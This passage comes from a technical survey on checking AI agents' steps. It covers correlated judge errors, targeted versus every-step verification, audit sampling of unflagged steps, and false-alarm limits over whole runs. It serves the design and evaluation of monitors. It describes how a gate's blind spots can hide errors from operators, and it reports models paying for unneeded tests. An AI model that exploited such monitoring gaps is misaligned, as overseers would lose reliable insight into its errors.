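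### Panels of judges

Studies of model judges are closer to checking, because they measure wrong verdicts. They often convert the average correlation r between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and by this formula adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and an expected 94% or so for nine independent judges.

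When all nine judges gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time. That is far better than any single judge, but an operator who assumed the judges' errors were independent would have expected almost no errors. The figures probably overstate the problem for an agent's steps, because many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous and a verdict counted as right if it agreed with most of 100 people.

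Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers.

These equivalents can still understate missed errors. Suppose ten checks each catch 80% of all errors, but a tenth of errors are invisible to all of them. The correlation between their misses is then 0.44, and the formula counts them as two independent checks. Together the ten checks miss 10% of errors, compared with 4% for two independent checks.

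### Choosing a second check

Several results suggest that repeating the first check is a poor choice of second check, though it is the simplest. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), teams of up to 30 copies of a small model estimated unknown quantities. The copies' errors varied almost independently around the model's average error on each question, but that average error was often large. Averaging 30 estimates reduced the error by a median of only 1–2%, whereas it would have reduced it by 57–85% if the estimates had been unbiased as well as independent.

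Chen found that errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. For two checks, the correlation r is enough to calculate the share of errors that both miss, which is (1 − t)² + r × t(1 − t). The next table assumes that checkers' misses and false alarms are as correlated as the errors in these answers, and uses t = 0.8, f = 0.1, p = 5% and L = 1,000.

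| Second check | Errors that both miss | Independent check that would add as many catches | Net gain from the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again (r = 0.80) | 16.8% | One with t = 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Different model (r = 0.42) | 10.7% | One with t = 0.46 | 3.23 |
| Independent check (r = 0) | 4.0% | One with t = 0.80 | 6.20 |

A quick test that catches only half of all errors adds more than a second model that catches 80% of them, if the test's misses are independent of the first model's.

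Changing the instructions doesn't seem to make a model's errors more independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The prompt style made almost no difference to how often programs failed on the same inputs, and the language made a moderate difference. Combining different models helped most, but majority voting still gained less than half of what would be expected if errors were independent, and no combination was better than the best single model.

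Voting can still remove many errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron and colleagues reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131 by taking a majority vote among three programs written by agents. The same paper cites a theory by Littlewood and Miller in which well-chosen methods can do better than independent ones, because each is strong where the others are weak. A code reviewer and a test suite may complement each other in this way more than two reviewers would. But if both rely on the same mistaken specification, they will pass a program that correctly implements it, and only a check on the specification can catch the error.

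## Measured comparisons of targeted and uniform checking

Operators rarely know how often a checker and a gate, or two checkers, miss the same errors, so these calculations can only narrow the choice. A more direct test is to run one agent on the same tasks with no checks, with targeted checks and with checks at every step. Few researchers have done this. The checkpoint experiments on GPT-6 Astra, for example, compared checking intervals, not ways of identifying risky steps.

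### 500 coding tasks

The most direct comparison comes from Zou and colleagues, who built SWE-Verifier, a small model that scores each action a coding agent proposes. If the score is below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives, SWE-Verifier scores those too, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. Otherwise, the agent carries out the original action. SWE-Verifier therefore both triggers the check and performs it. Zou and colleagues trained it on 30,000 actions that GPT-5.6 had scored with access to each action's immediate result.

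The experiments ran two agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The table gives costs relative to the same agent without checks, and the figures after ± are the spread between runs. "Small model" means Qwen3.5-4B, from which SWE-Verifier was trained.

| Policy | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
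| Every step, agent's own model chooses | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, small model chooses | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Targeted, small model without training | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Targeted, SWE-Verifier | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

SWE-Verifier requested alternatives at 3.43% of MiniMax's steps and 3.59% of DeepSeek's, or about 1.5 steps per run. The fairest comparison of uniform and targeted checking is between the third and fourth rows, because both use the same untrained model. Targeted checking solved slightly more tasks with both agents and cost just over half as much.

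Checking every step shortened runs by 17% for MiniMax and 19% for DeepSeek when the agent's own model chose the actions. But Zou and colleagues calculate that runs would have to be about 66% shorter to offset the added checking.

### How large the gain is

The difference in cost between targeted and uniform checking is too large to be due to chance, but the gain in tasks solved over no checking is less certain. With SWE-Verifier, MiniMax solved 1.73 percentage points more tasks and DeepSeek 1.67, or between eight and nine more tasks out of 500. If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, these gains are about 1.8 and 2.5 standard errors. With so few runs, neither gain would pass the usual 5% significance test, but their average would, at about 2.9 standard errors.

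The MiniMax figure of 77.20% is probably inflated, because Zou and colleagues set its threshold using 202 of the same 500 tasks and because it is the best result from four versions of the verifier. The DeepSeek threshold is less of a concern, because they used the same one for every version and didn't tune it. Both agents solved more tasks with each of the four versions than without checking, though the comparisons for each agent share one baseline.

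The 9% extra cost for MiniMax equals the cost of 45 unchecked runs per 500 tasks. If the gain is real, that is about five runs for each additional task solved. An unchecked agent averages 1.3 runs per solved task, so the additional solved tasks are expensive but may still be worth it.

These costs leave out the small model, which Zou and colleagues count as free because it runs locally. But it has to score every action, so its cost is the g in the gate formula, which applies at every step. Suppose reading makes up four-fifths of the agent's cost, as in one of their cost analyses, and the small model reads the same history once per step at a tenth of the price per token. The overhead would then rise from 9% to 17%, and each additional solved task would cost about as much as ten runs. The SWE-Verifier version in the table also makes two calls per action instead of one. Even so, using the small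 model would be much cheaper than having the agent's own model choose at every step.

The measured costs are noisy too. One version of SWE-Verifier called for alternatives at 0.45% of MiniMax's steps, about once in every five runs, and the cost rose by 5%. Two extra proposals at each of those steps should add only about 1%, so most of the increase probably comes from chance differences between runs.

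### Which steps, and how many

Before building SWE-Verifier, Zou and colleagues tried checking MiniMax's steps at different points in its work. A 27-billion-parameter model sorted the steps into phases, and MiniMax chose among up to five of its own proposals at each checked step.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
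| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While fixing it | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| At closeout | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking only at closeout, when the agent is finishing the task, did best, and checking every fifth step did worst. The theory would predict this if mistakes at closeout are unusually harmful or easy to correct. But every row except the baseline comes from a single run. The gap between closeout and every fifth step is 1.6 points, or eight tasks, and if single runs vary as much as the baseline did, two identical policies would often differ by that much. The costs also exclude the model that labels the phases, which a fixed interval doesn't need, so even the small cost advantage of closeout checks is uncertain.

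A later test varied the threshold on 202 tasks whose outcomes differed a lot between runs. Without checks, MiniMax solved 68.48% of them, with a spread of 3.48 points.

| Steps at which SWE-Verifier called for alternatives | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 72.28% | 1.02 |
| 5.8% | 71.95% | 1.24 |
| 11.7% | 71.95% | 1.30 |
| 100% | 67.16% | Not stated |

The success rate hardly changed as the share of steps checked rose from 0.5% to 12%, then fell by about five points, or ten tasks, when every step was checked. Given the spread, some of that fall may be chance, but there is still little sign here that more checking helps.

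Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier can recognize a bad action but can't reliably rank several similar ones because it was trained to compare very different actions, from both weak and strong models. In use, all the candidates come from one agent and may differ only slightly. Their results with a stronger chooser fit this explanation. At the second threshold, the agent solved 73.27% of the tasks when the small model acted only as the gate and MiniMax chose among the candidates, compared with 71.95% when the small model did both jobs.

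Knowing about the checks can also change the agent's behavior. In one variant, Zou and colleagues told MiniMax that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. MiniMax then solved 69–70% of the 500 tasks, over five points below the baseline and well outside the baseline's spread. Its behavior differed in the early steps, when it would normally move from exploring to fixing.

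### Choosing an action instead of finding an error

These results don't translate directly into the single-step model, because SWE-Verifier is meant to pick the best of several actions, not to decide whether a step is right or wrong. Zou and colleagues define the ideal gain from this as the expected success rate after the best candidate minus the expected success rate after a typical one.

Suppose the agent's next action is equally likely to be good or poor, and the agent solves the task 80% of the time after a good action and 60% of the time after a poor one. A single proposal gives a 70% chance of success. With three proposals and a perfect chooser, at least one is good 87.5% of the time, and the chance of success rises to 77.5%. Now suppose the agent has misunderstood the task and every action it proposes leads to success 20% of the time. Choosing among the proposals gains nothing, even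 though the error rate is very high. The gain from choosing depends on how much the proposals differ, whereas the value of an ordinary check depends on whether the step is wrong and whether rework can repair it.

False alarms also do less harm, because the agent's original action stays among the candidates. An unnecessary call for alternatives uses some extra tokens, but it replaces a correct action only if the verifier then selects a worse one.

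Zou and colleagues therefore measure the flag rate q, most of the cost and the net effect on success, but not the error rate p, the capture rate s, or the true- and false-positive rates. They also put no value on a failed task. Their results show that targeting worked better than uniform checking, but an operator can't calculate a break-even error rate from them.

### A critic for uncertain steps

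Park and colleagues, studying when an agent should consult a critic, found a larger difference with a much weaker agent. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. At each step the agent chose from a list of permitted actions. If its probabilities were spread over many actions, or its two most probable actions were nearly tied, it consulted the critic and took the critic's suggestion. The critic was the same model with different instructions. The agent also retrained on its successful runs as it went along.

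| Critic consulted | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.0% | 50,000 |
| At every step | 62.0% | 282,000 |
| At uncertain steps | 78.3% | 56,000 |

Consulting the critic at every step was much better than never consulting it, but consulting it only when the agent was unsure was better still and took a fifth as many tokens. A likely reason is that the critic, which is no more capable than the agent, sometimes replaced good actions with bad ones. Targeted checking gave it fewer good actions to replace.

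The gap between targeted and uniform checking depends on the setup. Another system that consulted a critic at every step, with the same retraining, solved 74.2% of the tasks using 341,000 tokens. Targeted checking solved only five or six more tasks, which could be due to chance, but its saving in tokens was even larger.

Park and colleagues measure the cost of the checks and how often the gate used them. The gate used 2.85 checks per task early on and 1.10 later. They don't report how many of the agent's actions were wrong or how often the critic was right. Their gate also needs a probability for every permitted action, which isn't available for a coding agent that can type any command.

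Better agents got the same result without a critic. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model solved 77.2% of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 80.6% using 32,000 tokens, though its tokens cost more.

### A second look or a longer first attempt

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested this kind of alternative directly. The checks were on whole answers to questions, not the steps of an agent, so the results don't show how errors carry forward. But the paper does measure how often checking turns a right answer into a wrong one, which the agent studies leave out.

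Their model, Qwen3-4B, first attempts a problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A gate then predicts whether a second look would repair the answer. If so, the same model runs at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, and changes the answer only if a check fails. These are the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Policy | Right answers | Right answers made wrong, as a share of all | Tokens per problem |
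|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempt, no check | 59.0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| Check the 48.2% that the gate selects | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| Attempt with twice the limit, no check | 76.0% | 0% | 5,124 |

Targeted checking more than halved the harmful changes compared with checking every answer, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also raised accuracy by 0.8 points, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

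Dip and colleagues also tested two other question sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning). The harmful changes and the net change in accuracy can be used to calculate the share of wrong answers the check repaired (tc in the single-step model) and the share of right answers it spoiled (fh). These shares give a break-even error rate for an operator who cares about accuracy but not tokens.

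| Questions | Error rate before checking | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 41.0% | 46% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 19% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 23.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 51% |

Checking every answer was clearly worthwhile on MATH500. On GSM8K it didn't change accuracy, so the error rate there equals the break-even rate. On CommonsenseQA it lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. Errors were more common there than on GSM8K, but the check corrected few of them and changed many right answers to wrong ones. An operator who knew only the error rates would have chosen to check CommonsenseQA before GSM8K.

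The gate mostly learned to recognize attempts cut off by the token limit. On MATH500, the limit cut off 45% of first attempts, and only 12% of those had the right answer. Checking raised that share to 49%. Of the attempts that finished normally, 98% were already right, and checking them all did slightly more harm than good. On GSM8K, the limit cut off 2.9% of attempts and the gate selected 3.0%. A simple gate that used signs such as whether the attempt had finished did almost as well as one built on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model (75.9% versus 76.3% on MATH500). The token counts don't include running the gates.

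If most of the errors come from running out of tokens, an obvious remedy is to raise the limit. On MATH500, doubling it raised accuracy by 17.0 points and added an average of 811 tokens per problem, while targeted checking raised accuracy by 17.3 points and added 2,791 tokens. On GSM8K, the higher limit matched the accuracy of targeted checking and used slightly fewer tokens than the original limit, because fewer attempts needed an extra call to extract an answer. Deming described the same choice in factories, between inspecting the output and improving the process that makes it.

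Dip and colleagues recommend setting the limit for the first attempt before adding any checks. They didn't test targeted checking with the longer attempt, so it may still help there. But it would have to find a different kind of error, since the longer attempt would leave fewer unfinished answers for the gate to detect.

Another alternative to checking is to make more attempts. *When To Solve, When To Verify*, a 2025 paper, compared two methods with the same computing budget. One generated many solutions and took the most common answer, and the other generated fewer and used a model to verify them. Generating more solutions worked better at low budgets. Verification worked better only at higher budgets, and even then the best plan increased the number of solutions faster than the number of verifications.

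### Asking the user when the answer is worth it

The gates so far use a score and a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, instead had an agent estimate the value of the information it would gain by asking its user a question before acting. Asking a question corresponds to checking a step, and acting immediately corresponds to accepting it.

The agent considers several questions and values each one by Raiffa and Schlaifer's method. A language model estimates what the user might want and how they might reply. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is positive.

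One test mixed two guessing games, identifying an animal (worth 1) and diagnosing a patient (worth 10). The table compares the rule with the best of several simpler policies, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing. Dong and colleagues picked the best simpler policy separately for each question cost, after seeing the results.

| Cost per question | Best simpler policy | Its score | Score of the value rule |
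|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The rule did well without a tuned threshold when the penalty per question was low. It also responded to the stakes. In the paper's main results, when the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the agent cut its questions about animals from 8.5 to 4.2 per game but its questions to patients only from 7.6 to 7.0.

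The last two rows are less encouraging because the agent did worse than if it had asked nothing, a policy anyone could have chosen without hindsight. A rule with accurate estimates should never do worse on average than asking nothing, so the agent must have overestimated the value of its questions. Choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates probably contributes, because the highest is often too high.

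Uniform checking can score higher when the question cost is very low, because there is little to gain from choosing which checks to make. With GPT-4.1 and a question cost of 0.01, always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40 and the rule scored 14.14. At a question cost of 0.05, the rule scored 9.07 and the best fixed number of questions scored 8.30.

Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities matched the outcomes reasonably well for animals and less well for diagnoses. However, they assumed a constant cost for each question. Nobody measured how much an interruption burdens a real user, and the table shows that the best policy depends heavily on this cost.

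*From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses planning problems in which a solver calculates exactly how much each missing fact can change the best decision, so the researchers don't have to rely on a model's estimate. Other systems use the term "value of information" more loosely. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it is a score with fixed weights for signs of progress, and most of the benefit came from a penalty on further searching when the budget was tight.

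### Testing first when unsure

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave an agent the probabilities and let it decide. In their first experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts and could look each one up before answering. A right answer scored 1 without a lookup and between 0.10 and 0.65 after one, with the lower score drawn at random for each question.

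The best rule is for the agent to look up the answer if its chance of being right afterwards, times the reduced score for a right answer after a lookup, is at least its chance of being right now. Lookups led to right answers 58% of the time, so if the agent has a 20% chance of being right now, a lookup is worthwhile when a right answer afterwards still scores at least 0.35.

| Policy | Questions looked up | Right answers | Average score |
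|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent decides unaided | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent decides, given its chance of being right | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Looking up a random 65% of the questions would have scored about 0.218, between the two uniform policies, as the all-or-none result implies. Targeting scored much higher. Part of that gain requires knowing only how much a lookup would reduce the score, and nothing else about the question. Looking up every question for which a right answer would still score above 0.39 gives about 0.261. The rest of the gain comes from the agent's sense of which answers it knew.

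The prices also favor targeted checking. They make always checking and never checking almost equally good on average, and information about individual cases is most valuable when those two options are close.

Telling the agent its chance of being right raised the score by 0.010, which is small for 1,000 questions. Ding and colleagues first had to correct those chances, because the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. The correction reduced the average gap to 3 points.

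The second experiment is closer to an agent's work. The agent had to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the filename. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run code based on its guess, and each action reduced the final score. Training the agent on this task raised its average score from 0.229 to 0.259, but it always ran a test before its first attempt, however much each action reduced the score. When Ding and colleagues also gave it estimates of the likely formats, it tested less when tests reduced the score by a relatively large amount, and it scored 0.268.

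Both experiments vary the checking cost K and measure how accurately the agent estimates its own error rate. The prices are invented. The file-format tests are never wrong, so the experiments don't show how the agent would perform if tests raised false alarms or missed errors.

### Leaving the decision to the agent

Many models pay for checks that aren't worth the cost, even when they have all the numbers. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they worked with unreliable partners. The instructions stated every probability and cost needed to calculate the best decision. In 74 of the scenarios, the model could first pay to test one of two partners, and the test was worth its cost in 42 of them.

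GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios. The other models often tested too much. In the 32 scenarios where no test was worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models together bought 108 such tests, and 61 of them could not have improved the next decision, whatever the result. One of the other tests lowered the expected loss by 0.046, and six of the seven models paid 0.30 for it. Some models also skipped tests they should have bought, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 cases.

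Giving the models the exact probabilities helped less in Chu and Huang's scenarios than in a simple game that Ding and colleagues used. In the game, it raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B followed the best policy from 23% to 94%. In the scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. The agent could have worked out the probabilities itself in the scenarios, unlike in the game, and the harder part was seeing whether a test would change what came next.

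An operator can also tell the agent the price of a check and let it decide when to stop checking, or enforce a stopping rule. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) compared the two for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 200 questions, with a price of 0.05 per search. Stating the price raised the average score by 0.154 over the unaided agent's. The score was also 0.213 higher than with the enforced rule, after counting the extra calls the rule needed to judge whether to stop. Some of this advantage comes from fixes to the output format that the earlier runs lacked.

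## Estimating the inputs and testing the policy

So far the running example's error rates and costs have been given. An operator has to estimate them, and can do so in five stages:

1. Log the cost of every step, check and redo, along with the gate's score and the check's verdict.
2. Label a random sample of steps as right or wrong.
3. Estimate p, t and f from the labels.
4. Choose a policy and test it on new runs.
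5. Keep auditing a random share of all steps, including those the policy leaves unchecked.

### Costs and labels

K and R can be estimated from the logs if the logs include the time people spend on false alarms. The best available evidence for L may be a list of past incidents with a rough cost for each, because few organizations estimate the cost of errors that got through.

A label is the verdict of a review careful enough to treat as correct. Suppose the operator labels 400 random steps and runs the example check on all of them. The review finds 20 wrong steps and 380 right ones. The check flags 16 of the wrong steps and 38 of the right ones.

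| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 5% | 3.1% to 7.6% |
| True-positive rate (t) | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| False-positive rate (f) | 10% | 7% to 14% |

The estimate of t is the least certain because it rests on only 20 wrong steps. If t were 56%, the break-even error rate would be 3.9% instead of 2.7%. That is still below 5%, so the check is probably worth running, but its net value could be from 0.6 to 2.3 per step.

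The labeled steps should come from many runs. In the earlier example where one run in ten had an error rate of 30% and the rest 1%, labeling eight complete runs of 50 steps would estimate p about as precisely as labeling 37 steps from separate runs. Each label takes longer when the steps come from separate runs, because the reviewer has to read what led up to the step. The operator should still label some complete runs to find out whether errors cluster.

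Using the check's flags as labels and correcting for its mistakes takes less work. The estimated error rate is then (share of steps flagged − f) / (t − f), where t is the share of wrong steps that the check flags and f is the share of correct steps that it flags. The example check, with t = 80% and f = 10%, flags 13.5% of steps, which gives 0.035/0.7, or 5%. When errors are rare, this estimate depends heavily on f. With the same share of steps flagged, it would be 7.6% if f were 8%, and 2.2% if f were 12%.

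*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same two rates to study how well verifier models help estimate another model's accuracy. It finds that a verifier can judge most answers correctly and still save few human labels. The saving depends on the gap between t and f, how precisely the operator knows them, and the verifier's cost. For some pairs of models, the verifier wasn't worth using no matter how much human labels cost.

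### Errors that the gate hides

Once targeted checking begins, the operator gets labels only for the steps the gate flags. These labels show how often flagged steps are wrong, but the operator can't calculate the capture rate without knowing how many errors are among the unflagged steps. If the gate stops flagging one type of error, the operator finds fewer errors and may conclude that the agent has improved, even though more errors are getting through.

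The remedy is to audit some unflagged steps at random. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps. The gate flags 200 of them, and a careful review finds 35 errors among those 200. The operator also audits 100 of the other 800 steps and finds 2 errors. Each audited step represents eight unflagged ones, so the gate has missed about 16 errors, and its estimated capture rate is 35/(35 + 16), or 69%.

But 2 errors are very little evidence. The 95% interval for the error rate of unflagged steps runs from 0.24% to 7.0%, which means between 2 and 56 missed errors, so the capture rate could be anywhere from 38% to 95%. In the running example, the gate needs to capture 56% of errors to match full checking, so we can't tell from these audits which policy is better.

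A simpler test is whether the error rate among unflagged steps is below the break-even rate of 2.7%. If it is, a free gate is better than full checking. This test doesn't require an estimate of p, whereas the 56% figure depends on p being exactly 5%.

### How many audits are enough

The number of audits needed depends on how close the unflagged steps' error rate is to break-even. The table gives the approximate number that would make the 95% interval exclude the break-even rate of 2.7%, if the audits found errors at exactly the true rate.

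| True error rate of unflagged steps | Audits needed | Loss per unflagged step from the wrong policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 1.64 |
| 1% | 350 | 1.27 |
| 2% | 1,900 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 280 | 1.65 |

If the 2% estimate is right, settling the question takes about 1,900 audits. At 100 audits per 1,000 steps, that means 19,000 steps, or 380 runs of the example agent.

The last column suggests that the operator may not need to settle this, because choosing the wrong policy loses little when the error rate is close to break-even. A rate near the current upper limit of 7.0% would be more serious, since each unchecked step would lose about 3.1. If 300 audits found 6 errors, the upper limit would fall to 4.3% and the worst plausible loss to about 1.1 per step.

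With L = 1,000, the break-even error rate is 0.25%. Almost the entire interval from the first 100 audits lies above that rate, so full checking is very likely better than the gate, and those audits would nearly have been enough to choose between them.

Audits also use up some of the gate's savings. If a careful audit costs 5, 100 of them cost 500, and correcting the 2 errors they find saves 180. The net cost is 0.32 per step of the run, compared with the gate's gain of 2.16.

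The operator may learn more from the same number of audits by choosing where to audit. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) considers postings that a language model sorted into two groups. About 13% belong in the smaller group, and the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected estimate depends on them. The paper recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged items, and choosing the unflagged ones where misses are most likely.

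For an agent's gate, those may be the steps that score just below the cut-off. The operator can audit them more often, as long as it weights each error found by the inverse of that step's chance of being audited. If the gate's scores follow the earlier cut-off table, the best allocation reduces the number of audits needed by only about 10%. If nine-tenths of the missed errors were in the riskiest tenth of unflagged steps, a third as many audits would be enough.

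An operator who recalculates the 95% confidence interval after every audit, and stops as soon as it excludes the break-even rate, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) avoids this problem with confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid whenever the auditor decides to stop. Its main case is auditing wildlife observations that determine payments in biodiversity credit programs. A simpler solution is to fix the number of audits in advance.

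### Which inputs matter most

Misestimating the error rate p does little harm when the operator is only choosing how far apart to space checks in a chain. Under the square-root checkpoint rule, checks and rework contribute equally to the overhead at the best interval. An operator who thinks p is four times its true value will check twice as often as is optimal. This doubles the overhead from checks and halves the overhead from rework, so the total rises by 25%. If the operator thinks p is a quarter of its true value, the interval doubles and the total rises by the same amount.

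Misjudging p by a factor of m multiplies the overhead by (√m + 1/√m)/2, so a twofold mistake adds 6% to the overhead and a tenfold mistake adds 74%. The exact law gives similar results. In the 16-step chain from Zhao and colleagues, with a check that costs as much as a step, checking every two steps instead of every four raises the overhead by 25%, and checking every eight raises it by 29%. The total cost rises by only 9% and 10%, respectively, because most of it is the work itself.

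The choice between targeted and uniform checking can be more sensitive, because a small change in one input can reverse it. The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the running example with a free gate that flags 20% of steps and captures 70% of errors.

| Input | Value in the example | Full checking is better than the gate if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Error cost (L) | 100 | Above 142 |
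| Error rate (p) | 5% | Above 7.3% |
| Capture rate (s) | 70% | Below 56% |
| Checking cost (K) | 1 | Below 0.37 |
| Rework cost (R) | 10 | Below 4.4 |
| False-positive rate (f) | 10% | Below 3.6% |
| True-positive rate (t) | 80% | No possible value |

The error cost is probably the input most likely to cross its limit unnoticed. More labels and audits will improve the estimates of p and s, but they don't show how much harm an uncaught error would do.

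Underestimating L is also much worse than overestimating it in this example. If L is estimated at 100 but is really 1,000, using the gate loses about 10.3 per step compared with full checking, or more than 500 per run. If L is estimated at 1,000 but is really 100, checking every step loses only 0.51 per step, or about 25 per run.

The gain from each policy is linear in L, so the operator should compare the probability-weighted average of L, rather than its most likely value, with 142. Suppose there is a 90% chance that L is 100 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000. The average is 190, so full checking is better than the gate even though L is probably 100.

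### Testing the chosen policy

A policy tends to look better on the runs used to choose it than on new ones. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by fixing their rule for choosing a policy before testing on new chains. The chosen policy failed on one of 100 chains, so the 95% interval for its failure rate has an upper limit of 5.4%. That was low enough for their 10% target but would have been too high for a 5% target.

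Comparing two policies by how many runs succeed takes far more data. SWE-Verifier raised the share of tasks that one agent solved from 75.5% to 77.2%. An operator would need about 9,500 independent runs with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. Running both policies on the same tasks would reduce this number. Few operators have that many runs, so most will have to rely on estimates of p, t, f and s, and use the full comparison only to catch large mistakes in the model.

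### False alarms that change over time

Published estimates of f are a poor substitute for the operator's own. *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues' test of fabricated citations, shows how much the setting matters. If the share of citations that were fabricated rose from 0.5% to 30%, the share of Claude Opus 4.7's flags that were correct would rise from 2.9% to 71.6%.

The real share of citations that are fabricated is uncertain. An audit of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, found fabricated citations in 53, but the check's precision depends on the share of citations that are fabricated, not the share of papers that contain them. Similarly, an operator who knows only how many runs failed can't easily estimate the error rate per step.

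False-positive rates also changed with the conditions:

- **Date of the test.** Between May and September 2026, the rate for Opus 4.7 rose from 7.2% to 15.4% on the same entries.
- **Wording.** Changing the instructions moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.
- **Newer material.** The rate for GPT-5.1 rose from 41% to 76% on papers published after its training data ended.

The first change could reverse a decision. With the running example's costs and a true-positive rate of 90.6%, it would raise the break-even error rate from 2.1% to 3.1%. At an error rate of p = 2.5%, a worthwhile check would start to lose money, even though neither the agent nor the operator had changed anything.

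### False alarms over a whole run

A false-positive rate that is acceptable for one step can be much too high if any flag stops the run. If the false-positive rate f is 10% and false alarms are independent, a run of 50 correct steps has a 99.5% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep this chance to 10%, f would have to be about 0.2%.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, limit false alarms over the whole run. Their method works with any verifier that scores a run after each step:

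- From past runs, it learns how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one.
- It calculates this ratio after every step of a separate set of successful runs and records the highest value in each.
- It sets the threshold so that, with high confidence, at most a chosen share of successful runs will ever exceed it.

Setting the threshold this way requires at least 29 successful runs to limit false alarms to 10% with 95% confidence, and at least 299 to limit them to 1%. The guarantee applies only if future runs resemble those runs.

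The next table gives the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, when the limit on false alarms was 40%.

| Rule for stopping a run | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score falls below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Score falls below a threshold set from successful runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

Calibrating the scores doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't limit how many successful runs reach a low score at some point.

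The token savings are less impressive than the detection rates. On the MATH problems, stopping runs early kept 86% of the right answers while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would save roughly as many tokens and keep about 84% of the right answers. The best result on any dataset kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

### Adjusting the policy during use

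An operator can let the policy adjust as errors come in instead of estimating every input first. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, simplify the two-threshold algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues to a single threshold. The system audits every decision that scores below the threshold and, like the original, a small random share of the rest. It controls the share of errors that escape auditing, which is 1 minus the capture rate if the random audits count as part of the gate.

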